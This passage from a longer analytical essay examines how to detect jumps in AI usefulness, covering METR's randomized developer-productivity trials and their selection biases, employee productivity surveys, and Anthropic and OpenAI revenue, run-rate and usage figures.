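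That is a lot of research for a company with several competitors to leave unused, so a backlog probably doesn't explain the whole sevenfold change, but it could explain much of it. If half as much research had been waiting, two units of the 2026 drop would come from earlier work, and the remaining 3.8 would imply a rate of about 4.6 units a year. Researchers would then have achieved six units in the previous four years, or 1.5 a year, so the true acceleration would be about threefold.

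The two explanations predict different results for the next base models. A backlog can only be used once, so if it explains the whole speedup, loss should soon go back to falling at about two units a year instead of seven. If AI is speeding up the research, the faster rate should continue after the backlog is used up.

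## METR's developer trials: measuring usefulness by random assignment

Analysts had to extend earlier trends to judge how unusual Claude Mythos and OpenAI's recent pretraining results were. A randomized trial uses a comparison group instead. Researchers randomly allow or forbid AI for each person or task, then compare the two groups over the same weeks.

Random assignment matters because people don't choose at random when to use AI. Suppose half of a programmer's jobs are easy and take one hour, and half are hard and take three, with or without AI. If the programmer uses AI only for the easy ones, then judging by the programmer's records, AI would appear to cut the time by two-thirds, though it has no effect. If a coin flip decides which jobs are done with AI, the two groups get roughly the same mix of jobs and average about two hours each. One group may still get more hard jobs by luck,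 and the confidence interval allows for that.

One trial can estimate how much AI helps at a given moment. To find out whether its usefulness has jumped, researchers have to repeat the trial as the tools change. METR tried this with software developers in 2025, but by the second trial many of them no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

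On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did the other 110 tasks without generative AI. The researchers calculated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers had described the tasks in advance, so AI could not improve the result just by making the code longer. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). Those counts can rise when code gets wordier or when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

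Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they thought AI had reduced the time to 48 minutes, but it had actually increased it to about 71. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

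Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely explanation, because developers who had used it before were slowed by a similar amount.

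Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's test tasks, so a model can do well on those tasks and still slow an expert down. In preliminary tests, agents using the same model could often write the core of a solution for these projects on their own, but they left out documentation, tests or required formatting. This resembles the invoice machine with a weak fifth component, since someone still has to understand the change and finish it. The slowdown may not apply to newer projects or unfamiliar code, where the researchers thought AI might help a great deal.

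### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and described it the next February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
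|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. But a missing-piece forecast depends on the change between trials. The ratio of time per task with AI to time without it was 1.19 in the earlier trial and 0.82 for the returning developers in the later one, a 31% reduction. If we treat the two estimates as independent and their intervals as 95% intervals, the reduction could be from about 5% to 50%. Taken at face value, this is better evidence that the tools had improved than that they had begun to save time.

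METR doubted the result because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so those most enthusiastic about it were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the conditions, though it attributed their reluctance more to rising expectations of AI than to the pay cut.

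A simple example shows the size of the bias that withheld tasks can cause. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks take equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, so the true average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds two-fifths of the tasks on which AI saves most, 50 of every 100 tasks in the trial's intended sample remain from one half and 30 from the other:

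(50 × 10% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 80 = 29%

The trial understates the saving by six points. This error can grow as AI improves, because people become more reluctant to do the work by hand. In the table's second column, AI has become much better at the tasks it was already good at, and developers withhold four-fifths of those tasks from the trial.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on half of the tasks | 10% | 10% |
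| Saving on the other half | 60% | 80% |
| Share of that other half withheld | Two-fifths | Four-fifths |
| True average saving | 35% | 45% |
| Saving the trial reports | 29% | 22% |

AI has become more useful, but the trials suggest the opposite. Such selection could therefore hide the kind of jump that a missing-piece forecast predicts.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to estimate how large the bias might be. The time saving was 6% across all the late-2025 tasks, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. The overall saving rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones AI had helped most.

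TFD gives the 20% only as a rough illustration that leans towards a large effect. The true figure could be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. For example, AI saves 90% of the time on a task that takes two hours with it and 20 without. But METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

Using several agents at once caused a different problem. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. If the developer records an hour for each task, AI seems to save no time, although it saved two hours out of three. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, and AI will seem to save less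 time than it does.

METR concluded that its results were probably a lower bound and that developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this partly on conversations with participants, and called the trial data very weak evidence about the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says the new data suggest "material acceleration". Both descriptions indicate an increase, but testing for a jump also requires knowing how large the increase was.

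### Why the trials don't form a time series

Programmers saved far more time in an earlier and much simpler trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). They had to write a basic web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. In date order, the results in programming go from 56% less time to 19% more, then to between 4% and 18% less. Reading them as a time series would imply that AI became much worse between 2023 and early 2025 and then partly recovered.

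The tasks and the people explain this pattern better. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. Participants in the Copilot trial also started from scratch, while METR's developers were changing large programs they had known for years. Most studies find that AI helps less experienced workers more. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and the least experienced gained most. That study compared staff who got the assistant at different times, rather than assigning it at random.

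A change in the mix of people or tasks can produce a trend even if the AI never changes. Suppose a tool always cuts the time spent on unfamiliar code by 50% and increases the time spent on familiar code by 10%. A trial will show a saving of 38% if 80% of the work is on unfamiliar code, but only 2% if 20% of it is. METR's two trials have this problem because the new recruits came from more varied projects, some of them smaller and newer. The ten returning developers are a better comparison, but the group is small and its members chose to come back.

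Trials outside programming are even harder to place on the same scale. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reported a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial measured success or failure at unfamiliar physical work, which can't be converted into a percentage of time saved by an expert programmer.

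Novices' lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply in writing, is the obvious explanation for the biology result, but bad advice may also have contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial with newer models might find a real effect. Only a new trial can settle this, because if practical skill was the only missing piece, correct instructions would change little.

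### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys cost much less than trials, and a company can use them for models it hasn't released. The fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, for example, was the average answer in a poll of about 130 Anthropic employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the poll, not even the question or how long people spent answering. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI was helping as much as if the staff did everything 1.55 times as fast.

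Anthropic's surveys for its previous two Opus models had fewer than 20 respondents each. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave answers between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. Removing a single 700% answer lowers the mean to about 115%.

METR criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. It thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind, but for other reasons. The later Mythos poll had a much larger sample, but that doesn't correct the error if people misjudge their own speed in the same direction, as METR's developers had.

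METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers put it at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. METR thinks people naturally answer in terms of speed even when a survey is meant to measure value.

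The two can differ because people change what they do when some tasks become much quicker. A METR (2026) note on task substitution gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), so each kind of work is worth more when there is plenty of the other. The engineer does best by spending four hours on each kind, both before and after AI, so output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each.

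| What we compare | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| Time needed for the new day's tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

An engineer who looks back on the new day and imagines doing it all by hand will truthfully report a threefold gain, although the value of the work has risen much less. The gap between speed and value is wider for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. A new capability that made elaborate data displays almost effortless could greatly increase reported speed while adding little value. The tasks in METR's trials probably fall somewhere between the old and new ones, since developers chose them knowing that they might or might not get to use AI.

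Respondents to METR's survey also estimated how the value of their work had changed over time. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The estimates rise smoothly, but the 2025 figure relies on memory, and respondents may have assumed steady improvement. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the early-2025 trial made them more realistic, or because they gave it too much weight.

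### From faster work to faster research

Even if we measure accurately how much faster people work, we still don't know how much more their organisation produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all, rather than assigning AI at random. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Finished work, counted as tasks closed once the code was in use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

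The extra code had to wait for people to check it. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is the complementarity behind missing-piece forecasts, and here code review was the component that had not improved. The finding depends on early and late adopters otherwise following similar paths, an assumption a randomized trial would not need.

AI research also depends on computing power, as in Cotra's model. Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold gain in labour makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast comes from two steps. Research output grows with the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55 and with computing power raised to the power 0.45. If only labour speeds up, research goes about 2.1 times as fast, since 4^0.55 is 2.14. Research on better methods then accounts for about two-thirds of progress, and larger training runs account for the rest:

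⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ × 1 = 1.76

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. For the same fourfold gain, that range gives overall progress at 1.3 to 2.1 times the old rate.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain in labour without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under these assumptions, research output per person in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

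Kwa also checked what happens if coding and other research work are stronger complements than that model assumes. In the extreme case, code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided that people wrote the extra code because they needed it.

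That proviso is the weak point, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may produce code they barely need or enjoy using the tools. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI. If Kwa's central figure from that trial, 1.83 times, also describes how much AI inflates Anthropic's code, the true rise is 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is 2.1-fold. Kwa settled on about 2.5-fold but noted that others at METR disagreed.

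The table puts three estimates of the gain in labour through Greenblatt's formula.

| Estimate | Gain in labour | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 times | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's estimate from code | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 1.8 times |

The estimates don't all refer to the same month, and the staff may have meant something else by productivity. But most of the disagreement is about a quantity researchers could measure, and a well-run trial inside an AI company would reduce that disagreement more than further surveys.

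### Designing a trial that could detect a step

METR has proposed several replacements for its original design. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions. METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI, but those have no randomly chosen comparison group. The two proposals most relevant to detecting a step are giving everyone the same task and randomizing by developer rather than by task.

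If researchers assign a fixed task, participants can't withhold the work AI would help with most, and the researchers can reuse the task when a new model comes out. They need new participants each time, though, because people who have already solved the problem will be faster. A single task may also represent real work poorly, as the web server did. Some people will still refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

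In November 2026 METR piloted a version of the trial that avoids such refusals by giving every participant an AI model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant spent eight hours of active work speeding up a program that trains a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Counting only active human time also helps with the problem of agents working in the background.

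The speed-up depends on when researchers compare the groups. Suppose people using the older model cut the program's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first four hours, and then to 28 in the next four. If people using the newer model take 4.4 hours to reach 28 minutes, they are 1.8 times as fast, but at that point their program runs less than two minutes faster than the other group's. Researchers should therefore report the difference in results as well as the difference in time.

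A series of comparisons could distinguish a level jump from a slope change, which a single comparison between two models can't do. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and researchers test each one against its predecessor on the same tasks. Speed-ups of 1.2, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 would indicate a level jump with the third new model. If the last speed-up were also 1.8, the rate of improvement might have changed, and later comparisons would show whether the change lasted. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6, but without similar comparisons for earlier models, we can't tell whether the 1.8 speed-up between them is unusual.

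Small differences between trials would also be hard to detect. With margins of error like those of the early-2025 trial, two trials would have to differ by about 20% in time for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Halving those margins would take roughly four times as many tasks, or nearly a thousand per trial.

Randomizing whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, prevents people from choosing which tasks to submit. Researchers could then count everything a developer finishes in a month, including work done by several agents at once. But METR expects more people to refuse a month without AI than a few tasks without it. The results would also be less precise, because developers differ so much. If their speeds typically differ by a factor of two, a trial that divides 57 developers into two groups could easily find anything from a 30% decrease in time to a 40%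 increase, even if AI had no effect.

A company could avoid the refusals by randomizing when people get a new model. A randomly chosen half of the staff might start using it a month before the rest, who would keep the old one until then. This would measure the new model's effect on whole jobs when a missing-piece forecast predicts a jump. The company would need a measure of output that doesn't rise just because the code is longer, and it would have to keep the early group's work from helping the others. A month might also be too short, since people would still be learning what to use the new model for.

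## Coding agents: what revenue and usage figures can show

While METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI, many programmers decided that coding agents had suddenly become good. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's files, edits them, and runs commands and tests with little supervision. Willison (2026) calls the change the "November 2025 inflection point" in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. RC Random Chaos' *Six months of LLM progress*, a summary of Willison's talk, describes agents improving from often working to reliably working. That would be a payoff threshold, and crossing it should have made customers spend more. METR's trial data were weak evidence about the size of the change, but sales figures cover the whole period.

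### The winter of 2025 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex as a command-line program |
| May 2025 | Claude Code goes on general release, and OpenAI adds a cloud version of Codex |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic announces that Claude Code has passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue |
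| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6; analysts put Claude Code's share of public code commits at 4% |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue above $2.5 billion |

The launch months come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) gives the 4% estimate, which covers commits to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. The share had doubled in a month, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*. Claude Code's weekly users also doubled between 1 January and 12 February, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

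Most of this growth came too early for Opus 4.6 to have caused it. Opus 4.5 could have caused it, after a delay of a month or more. Programmers returning from holidays may account for some of the new weekly users, but holidays should affect the share of commits less, because people also write less code by hand then. Without similar figures for earlier months, we can't tell whether doubling so quickly was unusual.

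Claude Code's sales were only part of Anthropic's growth. Verity News reports the December announcement of a $1 billion run rate for Claude Code, and Anthropic wrote in February that the figure had more than doubled since the start of the year. Claude Code therefore added between $1.25 billion and $1.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate in six weeks. Anthropic's total rose by about $5 billion over the same weeks, so Claude Code accounted for 25% to 30% of the increase. Coding probably contributed more than that, because other companies pay Anthropic separately to use its models in their own coding tools.

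### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to pay-per-use customers by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly income from subscriptions. With $2.8 billion of usage sales and $0.7 billion of subscriptions, the run rate would be:

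13 × 2.8 + 12 × 0.7 = $44.8 billion

A run rate responds quickly to change, but it also multiplies accidental spending. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If all of that spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate.

The writer Ed Zitron doubted Anthropic's announcement of a $30 billion run rate. Willison (2026) replied that lying to investors would be fraud, and that the real numbers would come out when the company filed to sell shares to the public. They did so in October, and they broadly support the announcements. If the run rate grew smoothly from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion at the end of March, revenue for the quarter should have been:

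(30 − 9) ÷ ln(30 ÷ 9) ÷ 4 = $4.4 billion

The filing gives $4.7 billion.

### Revenue in logarithms

Suppose a company's revenue grows tenfold each year, from $1 million to $1 billion in three years. On a chart with a linear scale, revenue reaches 1% of the chart's height after one year and 10% after two, so it appears flat for two years and then takes off. A chart that ended a year earlier would show the same take-off a year earlier. The timing of the apparent take-off depends on where the chart ends, and the company did nothing special at that point.

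Logarithms remove this illusion because they turn equal percentage growth into equal steps. The base-10 logarithms of the company's revenue in millions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If percentage growth had accelerated, a step would be larger than the one before it.

The next table applies this to Anthropic. Sacra gives the quarterly figures for 2026 and the 2025 totals. The figures for the early 2025 quarters come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* and from the half-year total in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

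| Quarter | Revenue ($ millions) | Growth on previous quarter | Logarithm of revenue | Step in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 (Claude Code preview) | 373 | | 2.57 | |
| Q2 2025 (general release, Codex) | 787 | 111% | 2.90 | 0.32 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,385 | 76% | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| Q4 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 2,040 | 47% | 3.31 | 0.17 |
| Q1 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 4,731 | 132% | 3.67 | 0.37 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | 4.06 | 0.39 |
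| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | 4.23 | 0.17 |

The numbers in the last column vary, whereas steady exponential growth would make them all the same. Growth slowed for two quarters after Claude Code's general release, so the figures show no jump at that date. It was also slow in the quarter when Opus 4.5 was released, though the model was on sale for only the last part of that quarter. The growth rate was then more than twice as high for two quarters before returning to exactly its earlier level.

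Run-rate figures give finer timing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports Anthropic's run rate for the start and end of 2025 and for July 2026. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the July 2025 figure, *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* (Constellation Research) gives the February figure, *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* (SaaStr) gives the $30 billion figure, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the late May figure. The October figure is Sacra's estimate.

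| Period | Anthropic's run rate ($ billions) | Months to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 1 to 5 | 3.0 |
| August to December 2025 | 5 to 9 | 5.9 |
| 1 January to 12 February 2026 | 9 to 14 | 2.2 |
| 12 February to end of March | 14 to 30 | 1.4 |
| April to late May | 30 to 47 | 2.9 |
| Late May to end of July | 47 to 65 | 4.5 |
| August to October | 65 to 80 | 10 |

The acceleration had begun by 12 February. If Anthropic calculated that day's figure from the previous 28 days, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for only about a week of that period. But growth was fastest in the weeks after Opus 4.6 was released. An analyst could credit either model, or argue that customers were still discovering what Opus 4.5 could do.

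Epoch AI ran a formal test on the run-rate record in early 2026. A simple exponential curve, growing about tenfold a year, fitted Anthropic's figures very well, with an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of 0.98. The test found only one break, a slowdown to sevenfold a year in July 2025, and the evidence for it was weak.

A high R², however, is poor evidence against a break. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all seven revenue figures in the quarterly table has an R² of 0.99, although quarterly growth ranged from 47% to 144%. R² compares the line's misses with the total variation in the data, and revenue rose about 45-fold over the period, so even large misses barely lower it. Revenue was 21% below the line at the end of 2025 and 23% above it two quarters later.

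### A step or a return to trend

Whether this counts as a step depends on the counterfactual. One option is to assume growth continued at its last rate before 2026, 47% a quarter. Another is to assume it continued at the 2025 average of 76%.

| Quarter | Actual revenue ($ billions) | At 47% a quarter | At 76% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
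| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 6.5 | 11.2 |

Revenue was 1.6 times the slower baseline in the first quarter and 2.6 times in the second and third, which is close to a level jump spread over six months. It was 1.3, 1.8 and 1.5 times the faster baseline, so it rose above that trend and then began to fall back toward it. A forecast that revenue would reach double its trend within two quarters of Opus 4.5 would pass against the slower baseline and narrowly fail against the faster one.

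You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Opus 4.5 and that the faster growth may be temporary. They compare it to ChatGPT, which helped raise OpenAI's revenue from a reported $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold a year. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has no jump at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, though its slope may have risen around then. This gives some indirect support to the threshold explanation, since customers may have responded more to the models becoming good enough than to a leap in ability.

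Anthropic also took customers from its rivals, which raises its sales without making AI as a whole more useful. You and Bye therefore add Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates together. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Its growth also accelerated, and customers switching between the two companies can't explain that. However, the two companies use different accounting methods. Anthropic's produces larger numbers, so the total grows a little faster whenever Anthropic's share of it rises.

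### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Revenue depends on several things besides how useful a product is. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the summer of 2026, but there is little reason to think Claude had become less useful.

Price is the easiest to check. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cut revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%. This may overstate the effect, because lower prices probably encouraged some customers to use more. In general, though, price cuts can make revenue a seriously misleading measure of use. If a company halves its price and customers respond by using 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter even though they are getting more from the product.

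Competition probably mattered more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. It also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. OpenAI's finance chief told investors that the company's run rate had grown 70% in the same three months.

A shortage of computing capacity can limit revenue even when customers want to buy more. If a company is already selling all it can serve, its sales jump when a new data centre opens, and an analyst may credit whichever model came out that month. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It probably wouldn't have done this if it had plenty of spare capacity, but the filing doesn't show how many sales it lost.

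Subsidies have the opposite effect, since a company can increase sales by charging less than its costs. Anthropic doesn't seem to do this overall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of about $16.3 billion. Some heavy users on flat monthly fees may still cost more to serve than they pay.

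Sales effort and contracts affect when revenue rises. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and a deal of that size can raise revenue well before or after any change in the model. But about 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, so a signed contract adds little until the customer starts using Claude. Anthropic has also been moving large customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices. These deals make revenue steadier but slower to reflect falling demand, because a customer who loses interest has to keep paying.

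Spending on trials can inflate revenue for a while. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs. Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so stricter enforcement alone could visibly reduce revenue.

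### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers in between.

Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that much of the difference comes from how the companies count sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods because the companies play different roles in the sale. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

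Counting partner sales in full adds only the share that the partners kept. If they kept the entire price, $20 billion of partner sales would explain the gap. If they kept a fifth, it would take $100 billion, which is more than OpenAI's total on either count. The accounting explanation therefore works only if OpenAI records very little of what customers who buy through partners pay.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that around April OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models. Dina also describes conflicting accounts of the $70 billion figure's origin. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors, while The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after the finance chief's remark about 70% growth. Growth of 70% from $41 billion gives about $70 billion. If the September figure was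 really $50 billion, the same growth rate puts the June figure at about $29 billion.

An analyst looking for a jump in OpenAI's revenue could have reached very different conclusions that autumn. Its run rate had reportedly passed $40 billion in mid-August, a figure that still included the Microsoft sales.

| Comparison | Growth | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion in mid-August to $70 billion at the end of September | 75% in six weeks | 1.9 |
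| $40 billion in mid-August to $50 billion at the end of September | 25% in six weeks | 4.7 |
| The finance chief's figure, end of June to end of September | 70% in three months | 3.9 |

The top row compares figures that different people calculated in different ways, so the dramatic take-off it appears to show may partly reflect those differences. The middle row probably understates growth, because only the earlier figure includes the Microsoft sales. The figures in the last row are the most likely to be comparable.

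The full price is arguably the better measure of usefulness, since customers were willing to pay it, but using one method throughout matters most.

### Commits, lines and tokens

Usage figures avoid the accounting problems, but most of them measure activity rather than output. AI companies charge for usage by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose two agents fix the same bug equally well, and both run on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

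| | Efficient agent | Wasteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Lines of code added | 10 | 200 |
| Commits | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens read | 200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Customer's bill | $1 | $14 |

The wasteful agent scores five to twenty times as high on every measure except the one that matters, and it may also leave the customer with 190 extra lines of code to maintain.

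Extra code is sometimes useful. Some developers in METR's second trial reported that using AI changed the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests can make a program safer to change, but a line count doesn't distinguish them from padding.

The share of public commits also leaves out private company code, where much of the paid work happens, and counts only commits that analysts can trace to an agent. The share can't keep doubling, because at one doubling a month, Claude Code's 4% in early February would have reached 64% in early June and passed 100% in July. O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast more than 20% by the end of 2026, which requires just over two doublings in eleven months. Even if the forecast comes true, programmers may not be producing more software that anyone wants. Chen and Stratton found that firms that adopted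 coding agents wrote much more code without finishing significantly more work.

Token counts are also a poor way to compare companies. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't correspond directly to requests, users or spending.

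### Buyers who keep paying

Because customers pay by the token, revenue also partly measures activity, and the wasteful agent brings in 14 times as much money. Unlike a benchmark score, though, revenue depends on customers deciding that the result is worth the money. A customer who learns that another agent fixes the same bug for $1 has a reason to switch, and most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage with little or no notice.

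One purchase is weak evidence, since a firm may buy out of curiosity or because its competitors did. Repeat purchases are much better evidence, but total revenue doesn't separate them from first purchases. If every customer left after three months and each new group spent 47% more than the last, revenue would grow as fast as it would with loyal customers.

Net revenue retention divides what last year's customers spend now by what they spent then. Anthropic's was about 900%, so those customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had the year before, which abandoned trials can't explain. Total revenue had grown about 13-fold, which implies that around two-thirds of current revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

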